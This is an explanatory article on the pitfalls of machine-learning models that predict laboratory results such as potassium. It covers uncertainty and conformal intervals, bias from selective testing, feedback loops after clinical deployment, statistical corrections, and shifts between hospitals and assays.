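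Chiang and colleagues trained two models on the same features of the tracing, a classifier and a model that predicts the potassium value. The classifier detected 77.9% of low results, compared with 66.2% for the other model, but its specificity was lower, at 67.7% compared with 74.2%. Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 71.6% for the classifier and 71.1% for the other model. Most of the gain in sensitivity could have come from moving the cutoff.

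Von Bachmann and colleagues tried a middle ground between predicting a yes-or-no answer and predicting an exact value, sorting results into increasing numbers of classes. An ordinary classifier does not take into account that 5.5–6.0 lies next to 6.0–6.5, so it can give high probabilities to two distant classes and a low one to the class between them. Ordinal regression avoids this by estimating the chance that the result exceeds each boundary. The researchers concluded that models can classify results well this way, but that this does not solve the problem of predicting the actual concentration.

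Another approach is to make errors on extreme results count for more during training. Suppose that a group of similar patients has a 98% chance of a potassium of 4.2 and a 2% chance of 6.5. The ordinary best prediction is 4.25. If each error on a high result counts ten times, it becomes

(0.98 × 4.2 + 10 × 0.02 × 6.5) / (0.98 + 10 × 0.02) = 4.59

The prediction is now about 0.4 too high for 49 of every 50 patients and still about 1.9 too low for the other one. It is also no longer calibrated, so a doctor cannot read 4.59 as the expected potassium. Training the model on extra copies of severe cases has the same effect. Weights make sense when a missed case is much worse than a false alarm, but they do not help the model distinguish the two kinds of patient.

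### Predicting a range instead of a number

If a patient could either be healthy or have kidney failure, a doctor can't tell from a predicted potassium of 5.2 that the actual level could well be above 6. A model can instead predict a distribution, which gives a probability for every possible result. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) shows that when a forecast has two possible outcomes, a model trained on squared error predicts a value between them, while one trained to predict probabilities can represent both. LabTOP's digit probabilities are a rough version of such a distribution.

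Von Bachmann and colleagues trained neural networks on more than 290,000 tracings from six Stockholm emergency departments to output a predicted value and a standard deviation. Training penalizes a network when the measured result falls where its predicted distribution put little probability, which encourages wider distributions for unclear tracings. The researchers also used ensembles of separately trained networks. If the networks' predictions for a patient differ, that patient may be unlike those in the training data.

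The researchers described the uncertainty estimates as "not particularly well-calibrated." A bell curve also has thin tails, so a prediction of 4.85 with a standard deviation of 0.4 gives a potassium of 6.5 almost no probability, even if one patient in 200 with such a tracing has it.

Predicted uncertainty can be badly wrong. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction via Bayesian Uncertainty Weighting for Hierarchical Healthcare Data* (Amiri Shahbazi, Baheri and Azadeh-Fard, 2026) predicted the length of 61,538 hospital stays. One method, a Bayesian model, produced ranges that should have contained the true length 95% of the time but did so 14% of the time. The ranges averaged only 0.75 days wide, while the stays had a standard deviation of 7.1 days, so the ranges probably left out most of the variation between individual patients.

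#### Conformal prediction step by step

A prediction interval is a range that should contain the measured result with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Conformal prediction builds one from the errors a model has actually made, so it does not rely on the model's own estimate of its uncertainty. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe the most common version, which works like this for potassium:

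1. Train the model on one group of patients.
2. Apply it to a separate calibration group, say 999 patients, and record the size of each error.
3. Sort the 999 errors from smallest to largest. For 90% coverage, take the one in position 0.9 × (999 + 1) = 900. Suppose it is 0.66 mmol/L.
4. For each new patient, report the prediction plus and minus 0.66. A prediction of 4.5 becomes an interval from 3.84 to 5.16.

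If the new patient comes from the same population as the calibration group, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the 900th. This holds for any model, though a bad one will have wide intervals. The guarantee fails when new patients differ from the calibration group, as when coverage collapsed on another hospital's data in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026).

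#### Why the sickest patients may not be covered

A 90% prediction interval contains the true value for 90% of patients overall, but the sickest patients can fall mostly in the other 10%. In the worked example, the interval extends 0.66 above and below the prediction. Patients with a true potassium of 6.0 get an average prediction of 4.85, which gives an interval from 4.19 to 5.51. Only about 2% of these patients get an interval that includes 6.0, but they are so rare that overall coverage stays at 90%.

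Coverage can also differ between groups that a doctor could identify in advance. Amiri Shahbazi and colleagues divided hospital stays into fifths by how uncertain the predictions were. Their 95% conformal intervals had an average coverage of exactly 95%, but coverage was only 82% in the most uncertain fifth and 96% to nearly 100% in the other four. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025), coverage was above the target rate for harmless moles and below it for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) found the same problem in several clinically important groups in MIMIC-IV.

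One solution is to give wider intervals to patients whose predictions are more uncertain. Amiri Shahbazi and colleagues divided each calibration error by the model's predicted uncertainty before sorting, then multiplied the resulting cutoff by each new patient's uncertainty. Coverage in the hardest fifth rose from 82% to 91%, still below the 95% target. The Bayesian uncertainty was therefore useful for distinguishing easier cases from harder ones, even though it had failed badly as an interval.

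A hospital can also calibrate each group separately, for example by using only patients with kidney failure to set the interval width for that group. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this guarantees the average coverage within each group. But a 90% interval needs at least 9 calibration patients in the group, and a 99% interval needs at least 99. With fewer, the interval has to be infinitely wide. Even when a small group meets the minimum, the interval's width depends heavily on which patients happen to be in the group. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026), a study of Alzheimer's disease, found a rare group whose interval shrank to as little as a fifth of the usual width and missed the patients it was meant to cover.

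Dividing patients into ever smaller groups cannot produce a guarantee for each individual. When inputs vary continuously, as heart tracings do, no two patients have exactly the same one, so the data can never rule out that patients with a particular tracing have a very unusual potassium level. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that any method guaranteed to have 90% coverage for every possible tracing, whatever the population, must give each patient an infinitely wide interval at least 90% of the time.

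Separate calibration does not help the patient in the worked example either, because the intervals there already contain the true result for 90% of patients in every group with the same inputs. Nothing in the inputs distinguishes the other 10%, so a doctor could identify them only by doing the blood test.

Setting a very high confidence level can also protect against rare results, but the prediction intervals then depend on the few largest calibration errors. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends conformal prediction with a statistical model of rare events. Above the 95% level, its intervals stayed finite and had better coverage than the standard ones. Unlike standard conformal prediction, this method requires an assumption about how the largest errors behave.

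### Declining to predict

A model can also give no prediction, which is called abstention, so that the patient has an ordinary blood test instead. Von Bachmann and colleagues propose this for tracings with high predicted uncertainty. A doctor could then record a new tracing or order the blood test.

One possible rule is to give an all-clear only when the whole prediction interval lies below 5.5 mmol/L and to order a blood test otherwise. The table applies this rule to the worked example with intervals of different widths.

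| Interval | Width (mmol/L) | All patients given an all-clear | Patients with a true value of 6.0 given an all-clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | ± 0.66 | 98% | 49% |
| 95% | ± 0.78 | 96% | 29% |
| 99% | ± 1.03 | 82% | 6% |
| 99.9% | ± 1.32 | 48% | 0.3% |

With the usual 90% or 95% intervals, the rule wrongly clears a large share of patients with dangerous potassium levels. To reduce that share to about 1%, the interval must be about ± 1.2 mmol/L, and nearly 40% of all patients would then need a blood test. The other 60% might still avoid a test, but that is a smaller share than one might expect from an average error of 0.32. A model with better inputs, such as a recent potassium measurement, could clear more patients at the same risk.

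Accuracy figures are also harder to compare when models abstain, because leaving out difficult cases makes a model look more accurate. Chiang and colleagues removed stretches of tracing with severe noise or movement before testing their model. In a dialysis unit, the model would give no estimate during those stretches, and a restless or unwell patient may have more of them. A study of a model that abstains therefore needs to report how many patients got no prediction and the results of their blood tests.

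## How decisions to test and treat shape the data

A hospital has a patient's potassium result only if someone ordered the test. Clinicians choose whom to test (selective testing), so the recorded results do not represent all patients. Developers train most laboratory prediction models on such results and check the predictions against other results selected in the same way.

Doctors test sick people more often than healthy people. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) compared 10,000 patients who had received anesthesia, using the anesthesiologists' ratings of their general health. Patients in class 4, who have severe disease, had laboratory results on about five times as many days as the healthy patients in class 1. A researcher who keeps only patients with many results will therefore get an unusually sick group.

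Some models need an earlier test result to work from, so their developers have to leave out patients who were tested only once. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-based laboratory test reduction recommendation algorithm*, built such a model to identify unnecessary hemoglobin tests. They excluded 8,528 of 75,335 hospital stays because the patient had only one hemoglobin test. This was reasonable, since they did not intend to recommend skipping tests for those patients, but the model's reported accuracy does not apply to that group.

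### Calibrated for tested patients, wrong for the rest

Suppose 10,000 emergency patients have records that a model cannot tell apart. Of these, 2,000 look unwell in a way that nobody writes down, and 10% of them have hyperkalemia. The other 8,000 look well, and 1% of them have it. Doctors test 90% of the patients who look unwell and 10% of those who look well.

| | Patients | With hyperkalemia | Share |
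|---|---|---|---|
| Tested | 2,600 | 188 | 7.2% |
| Not tested | 7,400 | 92 | 1.2% |
| All | 10,000 | 280 | 2.8% |

A model trained on the tested patients will give everyone a 7.2% chance of hyperkalemia. The model is well calibrated for tested patients, whose actual rate is 7.2%, but its estimate is almost six times too high for untested patients.

The usual test set cannot reveal the error, because it is a random subset of the same 2,600 patients. If 900 of the untested patients had hyperkalemia instead of 92, the test set would be the same and the model would look just as well calibrated, but its predictions for untested patients would be too low.

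How much this matters depends on how the model is used. If it is used only for tests that doctors have already ordered, the tested patients are the right group to train it on, at least until doctors change what they order. If the hospital wants to find patients who need a test but have not had one, the model has to be accurate for untested patients.

#### Which accuracy measures go wrong

In *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022), Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen simulated selective testing to find out which measures it distorts. They created 10,000 artificial patients and a perfectly calibrated model, then hid some of the results in five ways. The model's true performance was an AUROC of 0.84 and a positive predictive value of 0.75.

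| Patients whose results remained | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Apparent calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random half | 0.84 | 0.75 | Correct |
| Mostly hard to predict | 0.68 | 0.63 | Correct |
| Mostly easy to predict | 0.91 | 0.85 | Correct |
| All the negatives, half the positives | 0.84 | 0.61 | Risk looks overestimated |
| All the positives, half the negatives | 0.84 | 0.86 | Risk looks underestimated |

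When patients are selected using only information that the model has, its calibration remains accurate, but its AUROC can be much too high or too low. Selection based on the result itself distorts calibration but not the AUROC. In the potassium example, doctors chose patients using an unrecorded sign that was related to the result, so the model was poorly calibrated. Its calibration looked good only because the model was trained on the same selected patients.

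A hospital will usually have a mixture of these cases, so a model with a good AUROC and calibration plot on tested patients may still perform poorly on untested ones.

### The information in an order

If doctors test the patients they are worried about, the decision to order a test provides information about the patient before the result arrives. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) measured how much information it provides. They used the records of all 669,452 patients seen at two large Boston hospitals in one year, covering 272 kinds of laboratory test, and tried to predict which patients would be alive three years after that year ended.

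The first analysis used only whether a patient had had a given test, along with age, sex and race. Having the test was statistically significantly associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests (86%). Patients who had the test were more likely to die for 211 of these, and more likely to survive for the other 22. Those 22 included cholesterol tests and others that doctors order at routine checkups, so the patients who had them may well be healthier than the rest.

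Agniel and colleagues then compared how well the result and the timing of the order predicted survival. One set of models used the value and whether the laboratory had flagged it as high or low. The other used the hour, the day of the week and the time since the patient's previous test of the same kind. At least one set improved on age, sex and race for 174 tests, and timing predicted survival better than the result for 118 of these (68%).

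The timing of a white-cell count can be more closely related to survival than the result. Of patients with a normal count at 4 a.m., 85.4% survived, compared with 93.0% of those with a low count and 91.4% of those with a high count at 4 p.m. Doctors seldom draw blood at 4 a.m. unless a patient is in the hospital and seriously ill. The difference in survival was larger when the time since the previous count was considered. Of patients with a normal count less than a day after another count, 78.9% survived, compared with 95.3% of those with a high count whose previous one was at least a year earlier.

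These models were deliberately simple, and one that also included diagnoses and drugs would presumably gain less from the hour of the test, because those inputs would already indicate who was in the hospital. Some analytes also rise and fall over the day for biological reasons. The study predicted survival rather than laboratory results, but Agniel and colleagues suggest that researchers who have insurance claims without test results could guess which results were abnormal by looking for tests that doctors repeated quickly. A laboratory prediction model can learn the same pattern.

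### Models that repeat the doctor's suspicion

Many models use the pattern of testing as an input. Of the 39 inputs to Huang and colleagues' hemoglobin model, 17 recorded only whether each laboratory test or vital sign was present. Other models use the times of orders, as LabTOP does with clock time, or the drugs a patient has received. Such inputs usually improve accuracy on old records, and they do no harm if doctors keep behaving the same way when the model is in use.

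Relying on doctors' treatment decisions is a problem when a model is meant to find cases that doctors have not suspected. Suppose that 100 patients have hyperkalemia, and doctors have already suspected it in 80 of them and given them calcium to protect the heart. A model can detect these 80 from the calcium alone. If it misses the other 20, its sensitivity is still 80%, which looks useful, but it has found nobody whom the doctors had missed.

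It may even make matters worse for the other 20. In the training data, patients without calcium or a quick repeat test mostly had normal potassium, so the absence of these signs makes the model more likely to predict a normal result. Its predictions will then be most reassuring for patients whose doctors have overlooked the problem.

False alarms can arise in the same way. Suppose that 5% of routine morning potassium tests are abnormal, compared with 30% of tests at 3 a.m., which doctors order only when they are worried. A hospital then uses the model to estimate every patient's potassium every hour. At 3 a.m., the model may estimate a 30% chance of an abnormal result for sleeping, stable patients, because worried doctors ordered nearly all the 3 a.m. tests in its training data.

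Developers can check for this problem by removing the suspect inputs and measuring how much accuracy the model loses, or by scoring the model separately on patients whose doctors had not yet reacted. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* includes control analyses of this kind, which measure how much its model gains from the pattern of testing. Removing the inputs does not guarantee a fix, because other inputs, such as a transfer to intensive care, may carry the same information.

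Some developers have made doctors' behavior part of what their models predict. Huang and colleagues describe earlier models that learned to predict whether a physician would order the next test, treating that as a measure of whether the patient needed it. They object that physicians' habits may not be a good guide when the aim is to reduce unnecessary testing. A model trained to imitate doctors who order too many tests will recommend unnecessary ones.

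Testing habits also differ from place to place. *On Missingness Features in Machine Learning Models for Critical Care* points out that physicians' willingness to tolerate uncertainty, the resources available and the local culture can affect which tests they order, so a potassium test at 3 a.m. may be a warning sign in one hospital and routine in another.

### Forecasts assume that treatment continues

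Treatment often changes a result before the laboratory measures it. Suppose that, in a hospital's past records, 90% of patients with a glucose of 300 mg/dL received insulin, and their glucose averaged 180 four hours later. The other 10% received none and averaged 290. If a model cannot tell the two groups apart in advance, its best forecast is

0.9 × 180 + 0.1 × 290 = 191

The forecast is accurate on average as long as doctors continue to treat nine patients in ten. But a doctor might read 191 to mean that the glucose is coming down by itself, and withhold the insulin. The result would then probably be closer to 290.

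Giving the model the patient's drug records does not solve this, because they list the insulin already given but not the dose that a doctor will give in the next hour. The same problem affects forecasts of potassium during dialysis or of hemoglobin before a transfusion. Estimating the current potassium level is safer, because later treatment cannot change it. But treatment already under way can still alter the relationship between the inputs and the result.

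The doctor in the example needs two forecasts, one with insulin and one without. Averaging past results separately for treated and untreated patients will not provide them, because doctors had reasons for treating some patients and not others. If they withheld insulin mainly from patients whose glucose they expected to fall anyway, the untreated patients' average of 290 is too low a forecast for a typical patient who goes without insulin.

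In a well-known case, a model trained to predict deaths among pneumonia patients assigned a lower risk to those with asthma. The usual explanation is that hospitals treated them more intensively. The prediction was correct for patients who got that care, but sending patients with asthma home because of it would have been dangerous.

### What happens once clinicians use the predictions

Before a hospital starts using a model, the main problem is that the data reflect past decisions about testing and treatment. Afterward, the model's predictions influence new decisions, which produce the data the hospital will use to evaluate and retrain the model.

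#### Skipped tests hide the model's errors

If a doctor skips a potassium test because a model predicts a normal result, nobody will find out if the true value was 6.2 mmol/L. Some of these patients will become ill and be tested later, but the later result will not show what their potassium was at the time of the skipped test. False alarms, however, are easy to count because they lead to tests.

When a hospital uses a model's predictions to decide whom to test, underestimates of risk can last longer than overestimates. Suppose that 4% of patients who take a certain blood-pressure drug have high potassium, but by chance only one of the 100 in the training data did, which would happen about 7% of the time. The model estimates their risk at 1%. If the hospital skips tests whenever the estimated risk is below 2%, it stops testing these patients, gets no new results from them, and keeps the estimate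 of 1% however often it retrains the model. If the model had overestimated the risk, testing would have continued, and retraining on the new results would have corrected the estimate.

This problem existed in medicine before doctors used software. *Feedback Loop Failure Modes in Medical Diagnosis* describes how studies of diagnosed cases shape doctors' idea of a disease, which then shapes whom they diagnose. If doctors tend to miss certain patients, those patients are also missing from the studies, and the next generation of doctors learns to miss them too.

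Skipping tests can also make a good model look as if it is failing. Corbin and colleagues trained models to predict whether hematocrit (the share of blood made up of red cells), sodium and troponin results would be abnormal. They used 60,000 orders for each test from Stanford's hospitals and clinics, and set aside the 2020 orders to simulate deployment. In the simulation, an alert advised against a test when the model predicted a normal or abnormal result with very high confidence. The simulation then removed the results of tests that had triggered an alert.

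The remaining cases were mostly the uncertain ones. The AUROC calculated from them was up to 20% below the true value, although the model had not changed. Corbin and colleagues warn that a hospital could scrap a successful tool because of such a drop. The simulation assumed that doctors would follow every alert. With real doctors, the drop would probably be smaller but also harder to correct, because nobody would know exactly how they decided which tests to skip.

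#### Retraining on altered results

Hospitals retrain models because patients and practices change. But if doctors have been acting on the predictions, the new data include the effects of their actions. Suppose a model predicts a 20% chance of high potassium tomorrow for a group of patients. Doctors stop these patients' potassium supplements, and only 5% go on to have a high result. A model retrained on these results predicts a 5% chance for similar patients, so doctors continue their supplements and the risk returns to 20%. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) analyzes this problem in general terms and shows that replacing a score that already guides treatment can lead to miscalibration.

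Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, used records from about 130,000 patients in New York and Boston to simulate how acting on a model's predictions changes later patient records. Their models predicted death and acute kidney injury in intensive care. When a model correctly predicted a bad outcome, the simulated doctors had some chance of preventing it. If they succeeded, the patient's record showed a good outcome.

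In the first simulation, a model predicting deaths in a Boston hospital was repeatedly used and retrained. Doctors prevented only 5% of the deaths that the model correctly predicted. After one retraining, the AUROC was 0.74, compared with 0.82 without intervention. With the alarm threshold set to detect 90% of deaths, specificity was 27% instead of 44%. Further retraining did not make performance much worse, and over all the cycles specificity averaged 48% instead of 60%.

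This is a large loss for so few changed outcomes, and another assumption may explain part of it. The simulation also changed the outcome to death for 1% of the patients correctly predicted to survive, to represent neglect by doctors who trusted the model. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients would die and that the model detects 90 of them with a specificity of 60%. Preventing 5% of the predicted deaths changes about 4 or 5 outcomes, and neglect adds about 5 deaths among the 540 patients correctly predicted to survive. These added deaths are particularly damaging because the threshold must drop to detect 90% of all deaths. Vaid and colleagues say that retraining does harm even without neglect, but the figures above include neglect.

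A second simulation showed that using one model can make a later one less accurate. Doctors first used a model to predict kidney injury, and preventing some of those injuries also prevented some deaths. The researchers then trained a new model to predict death. Its performance suffered less than in the first simulation. When doctors prevented half of the correctly predicted kidney injuries, the new model's AUROC was 0.83 instead of 0.86 and its specificity was 54% instead of 63%.

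The third simulation ran both models at once and assumed that acting on one prediction changed the patient enough to make the other out of date. When doctors acted on 10% of correct alarms, 259 predictions became invalid. At 75%, 12,803 did. The assumption is crude, since treating a patient's kidneys does not invalidate every other prediction. It is more plausible for some laboratory results than for others. A dose of insulin lowers potassium as well as glucose, so it would make a recent potassium forecast out of date but have little effect on a hemoglobin forecast.

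Vaid and colleagues point out that a model that estimates a patient's present state is not affected by this kind of change, because treatment cannot alter what was true when the data were collected. Retraining an AI-ECG model on potassium measured at the time of the tracing should therefore be safer than retraining a forecast of tomorrow's potassium, although selective testing remains a problem for both.

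#### When a wrong prediction comes true

In Vaid's simulations, the main damage came from correct predictions of events that doctors then prevented. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) looks at the opposite case, in which a false prediction comes true because doctors trust it. For example, a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, the doctors switch to palliative care, and the patient dies, so the prediction appears correct in the record.

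They simulated this with 31,269 intensive-care stays from Boston, in which about 10% of the patients died. Whenever the model wrongly predicted a death and the doctor trusted it, the simulation changed the patient's recorded outcome to death. The model initially raised false alarms for 20% of survivors. After each update, the researchers reset the alarm threshold to keep that rate at 20% in the accumulated data. But these data counted some false alarms as real deaths, so the false-alarm rate on separate, unaltered data kept rising.

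With one common type of model, the AUROC stayed stable because the updates moved the threshold toward healthier patients without changing how the model ranked patients. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would have missed the change in threshold.

Adam and colleagues also compared a model that they updated every year with one that they trained only once. The updated model was better without feedback but worse with it. When doctors trusted only some of the predictions, the false-alarm rate rose more slowly.

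The researchers call this a worst-case analysis, and for laboratory results it is even further from ordinary practice. Wrongly predicting a potassium of 6.5 does not change the potassium in the blood sample, so measuring it would reveal the error. The closest equivalent is a hospital that stores predicted results in the record and later trains a new model on them as if the laboratory had measured them. The new model would then learn to reproduce the old model's errors.

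### Accurate predictions that lead to harm

A model can also do harm without retraining. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of radiotherapy that relieves symptoms in patients with terminal cancer. A hospital has been treating everyone and wants to spare some patients the side effects. It builds an accurate model of six-month survival and treats only the patients with the best predicted survival. These patients have slow-growing tumors, but radiotherapy works better on fast-growing ones.

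To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose half of the patients have slow-growing tumors, and 60% of them survive six months with or without treatment. Of those with fast-growing tumors, 40% survive six months with treatment and 20% without it.

| | Survival, slow-growing | Survival, fast-growing | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, everyone treated | 60% | 40% | 0.60 |
| After, only slow-growing treated | 60% | 20% | 0.71 |

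The new policy of withholding treatment halves survival among patients with fast-growing tumors, but it raises the model's AUROC because the model had predicted that these patients would do worse. A forecast of kidney function could have a similar effect. If a model predicts that a patient's creatinine will stay high, and doctors therefore withhold a treatment that would have lowered it, the creatinine will stay high as predicted.

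When a model starts to guide treatment, a change in its AUROC cannot be interpreted without knowing how doctors treated patients before. Suppose a hospital starts giving a potassium-lowering drug only to patients with a high predicted risk of hyperkalemia, and the AUROC falls. If nobody received the drug before, the AUROC fell because high-risk patients benefited from the drug and now have fewer high potassium results. If everyone received it before, the AUROC fell because lower-risk patients lost the drug and now have more high results.

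These results come from a proof that assumes the model uses a single yes-or-no feature, the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one, doctors follow the model's threshold exactly, and the mix of patients stays the same. Real hospitals meet none of these conditions fully. The proof shows that an accurate model can do harm without its AUROC falling, but not how often this happens. In simulations under the same assumptions, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful cases with treatment effects of ordinary size, and in some of these cases the AUROC rose by more than 0.1.

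They also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it to choose treatments, its use has not changed the outcome it predicts. Either the treatments did not change, or they changed only for patients on whom treatment had no effect. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumors but only 20% survived, so the poor calibration did show that something had changed.

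This second result applies when doctors use a forecast to decide on a treatment that changes the value being forecast. It applies less well when they use the forecast only to decide whether to order a laboratory test. A model that correctly identifies a hemoglobin test as unnecessary saves the patient a blood draw without affecting the hemoglobin level, so it can be useful and stay perfectly calibrated.

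### Statistical repairs

Statisticians have several ways to correct for selective testing. All of them rely on assumptions about patients whose results nobody has.

#### Inverse weighting

Inverse weighting lets each tested patient stand in for similar patients who had no test. The weight is 1 divided by the probability that such a patient gets tested. In the potassium example, doctors tested 90% of the patients who looked unwell, so each of those results has a weight of 1/0.9, or about 1.11. They tested 10% of the patients who looked well, so each of those has a weight of 10. The weighted number of hyperkalemia cases is

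180 / 0.9 + 8 / 0.1 = 200 + 80 = 280

The weighted number of patients is 10,000, which gives the correct overall rate of 2.8%.

But inverse weighting works only if someone recorded who looked unwell, and in the example nobody did. An analyst would know only that doctors had tested 26% of these patients and would give every result the same weight of about 3.85, so the estimated rate would still be 7.2%. The method assumes that tested and untested patients with the same recorded information have the same average risk. Checking this assumption would require the missing results.

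The method also needs every kind of patient to have some chance of being tested. Analysts can partly check this, but they can't always fix it. If doctors never test a certain kind of patient, there are no results from that group to weight. Even if they test one in 100, each result counts 100 times, so one unusual patient can change the answer considerably.

Corbin and colleagues' weighted estimates recovered the true accuracy in all five of their simulations. However, the researchers had set the testing probabilities, even where these depended on the test result. A hospital would have to estimate these probabilities from its records.

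#### Modeling the decision to test

Another approach is to model the testing decision and the result together, allowing an unrecorded factor, such as how ill the patient looks, to affect both. This requires a variable that changes the chance of a test but has no other connection to the result. For instance, some emergency doctors order potassium tests for nearly all their patients and others for few. If patients see whichever doctor is free, the two groups of patients should be similar. Comparing their results then gives some idea of what the doctors who test less would have found if they had tested more.

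The method assumes that the doctor's habits are connected to the result only through testing. This would be wrong if doctors who test more also work the shifts with sicker patients, and the records may not show whether they do. The hour of the day cannot replace the doctor's habits in the method, because Agniel and colleagues found that it is closely tied to how ill the patient is. Without a factor that is connected to the result only through testing, the method depends on an assumed shape for the distribution of results, such as a bell curve, and nobody can check that shape among untested patients either.

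An analyst can also avoid these assumptions and calculate the full range of rates consistent with the data. In the example, 188 patients are known to have hyperkalemia, and anywhere from none to all of the 7,400 untested patients could have it too, so the overall rate is between 1.9% and 75.9%. Narrowing this range requires an assumption about the untested patients. More practically, the analyst can try several plausible rates for them and check whether the decision would change.

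#### Corrections for treatment and retraining

Similar weights can produce the two glucose forecasts a doctor needs, one with insulin and one without. Each treated patient then stands in for similar untreated patients, and vice versa. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend models that predict results under a stated treatment. These models usually assume that the record contains every reason for treatment that is also related to the result. If doctors withheld insulin because a patient had stopped eating, and nobody recorded the reason, the forecasts will be wrong.

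The treatment may also affect what gets recorded. *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making* gives the example of two fluids used in sepsis. Albumin costs more, so patients who receive it are more likely to have a billing code for sepsis. Among those who receive the cheaper fluid, only the most severe cases have the code. Comparing the two fluids only in patients with the code therefore makes albumin look better than it is.

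When retraining their models, Vaid and colleagues tried adding an input that marked patients whose doctors had acted on a prediction, and separately tried leaving those patients out. Neither fully restored the models' performance. In Adam and colleagues' simulation, the best practical method was to leave out every new patient who the model had predicted would die, which worked almost as well as an ideal method that removed only the wrongly recorded deaths. But leaving out patients with high predicted risk also removes many of the rare cases that are most useful for training. Unless the hospital records which predictions doctors acted on, it has to discard all the high-risk patients.

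Corbin and colleagues propose making part of the selection random. The software withholds a small share of its alerts, say 5%, so that doctors order those tests as usual. Each of these results then has a weight of 20 (1/0.05). Because the software sets the probability, nobody has to estimate it or assume that the record explains the doctors' choices. The weighted AUROC matched the true one in their simulations, though it became less precise as the share of withheld alerts shrank.

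Adam and colleagues had earlier rejected randomization, arguing that clinicians would lose trust in a model that treated similar patients differently. That objection is weaker against Corbin's proposal than against random predictions or random treatment, because under the proposal a patient whose alert is withheld still has the test the doctor was going to order.

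## What changes when the hospital, equipment or patients change

Even a model trained on results from a representative group of patients can fail on data unlike its training data. Researchers call this difference distribution shift. For laboratory predictions, it can come from a different hospital, a new analyzer, a new drug or just the passage of a few years.

### Three kinds of shift

Let X stand for a model's inputs and Y for the measured result. There are two ways to break down the probability of seeing a particular combination of the two:

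P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X) = P(Y) × P(X | Y)

P(Y | X) is the probability of a result given the inputs, and P(X | Y) is the probability of the inputs given the result.

In covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs changes but P(Y | X) stays the same. For example, if a hospital opens a dialysis unit, many more of its patients will have a creatinine of 8 mg/dL. Patients with a given creatinine will have the same potassium levels as before, but the model may predict potassium badly for the new patients because its training data included few like them.

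In prevalence shift, the rate of abnormal results changes but P(X | Y) stays the same. For example, a hospital might move an AI-ECG model from its kidney clinic to its emergency department, where hyperkalemia is rarer but has the same effects on the tracing.

Concept shift is a change in P(Y | X), the distribution of test results for given inputs. For example, if a laboratory replaces its potassium analyzer with one that reads 0.2 mmol/L higher, the same heart tracing will correspond to a higher measured potassium.

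*A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) notes that a purely statistical description of a shift in the data does not explain why it happened. If a hospital's average creatinine falls, its patients may be healthier or its laboratory may have changed its method. The model probably needs correction if the method changed, but may not if the patients are healthier.

Hospitals also differ in which tests they order and how often. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) treats this as a separate kind of shift, because the patients and their biology can stay the same while the recorded data change. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) gives an example from BEACON, an intensive-care model that predicts circulatory failure partly from lactate results. Among patients who developed circulatory failure within the next eight hours, the average risk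 score fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as the latest lactate result got older. A hospital that measured lactate less often would probably get lower scores for equally sick patients. The developers had looked for this effect before deployment and found little, but they had left out the times when lactate was missing.

### How a changed rate breaks calibration

Suppose a model flags 80% of patients with hyperkalemia and 10% of patients without it. Hyperkalemia affects 10% of patients in the hospital that supplied the training data and 2% in a second, otherwise identical hospital.

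| | First hospital (10%) | Second hospital (2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, per 1,000 patients | 170 | 114 |
| Flagged patients who have hyperkalemia | 80 (47%) | 16 (14%) |
| Unflagged patients who have hyperkalemia | 20 (2.4%) | 4 (0.5%) |
| AUROC | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The AUROC compares patients with and without hyperkalemia, so it does not depend on how common hyperkalemia is. But the model was trained in the first hospital, where 47% of flagged patients had hyperkalemia, and it will still estimate a 47% chance for flagged patients in the second hospital, where the true figure is 14%. Its estimate for unflagged patients is also about five times too high.

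This error is easy to correct if the new rate is known and nothing else has changed. The odds of hyperkalemia are 1 to 9 in the first hospital and 1 to 49 in the second, so the second hospital's odds are 9/49, or 0.18, times the first's. Multiplying the odds for a flagged patient (80 to 90, or 0.89) by 0.18 gives 0.16, a probability of 14%.

Hospitals with different disease rates usually have different kinds of patients too. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* took five models that had predicted kidney disease with an AUROC of 1.00 and tested them on a demonstration sample of Boston's MIMIC-IV database, where their AUROCs fell to between 0.48 and 0.58, close to guessing. The share of patients with the disease also fell, from 62.5% to 23.7%, but that change alone would not have lowered the AUROC. The sample lacked seven of the models' 24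 inputs, and its patients probably differed in other ways. The study was a deliberate stress test, so its results are not an estimate of how the models would perform at an ordinary second hospital.

### New analyzers and assays

An assay is the chemical method a laboratory uses to measure an analyte. Different assays for the same analyte can give different values, and even two laboratories using the same assay can get somewhat different values. Under US rules, a laboratory whose potassium results are 0.3 mmol/L too high and another whose results are 0.3 mmol/L too low can both pass.

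Small measurement differences matter most near a cutoff. In the earlier worked example, about 0.5% of patients have a potassium of 5.5 or more. With an analyzer that reads 0.2 higher, 1.4% would have a result in that range, so the number of patients with recorded hyperkalemia would almost triple without any change in their actual potassium levels.

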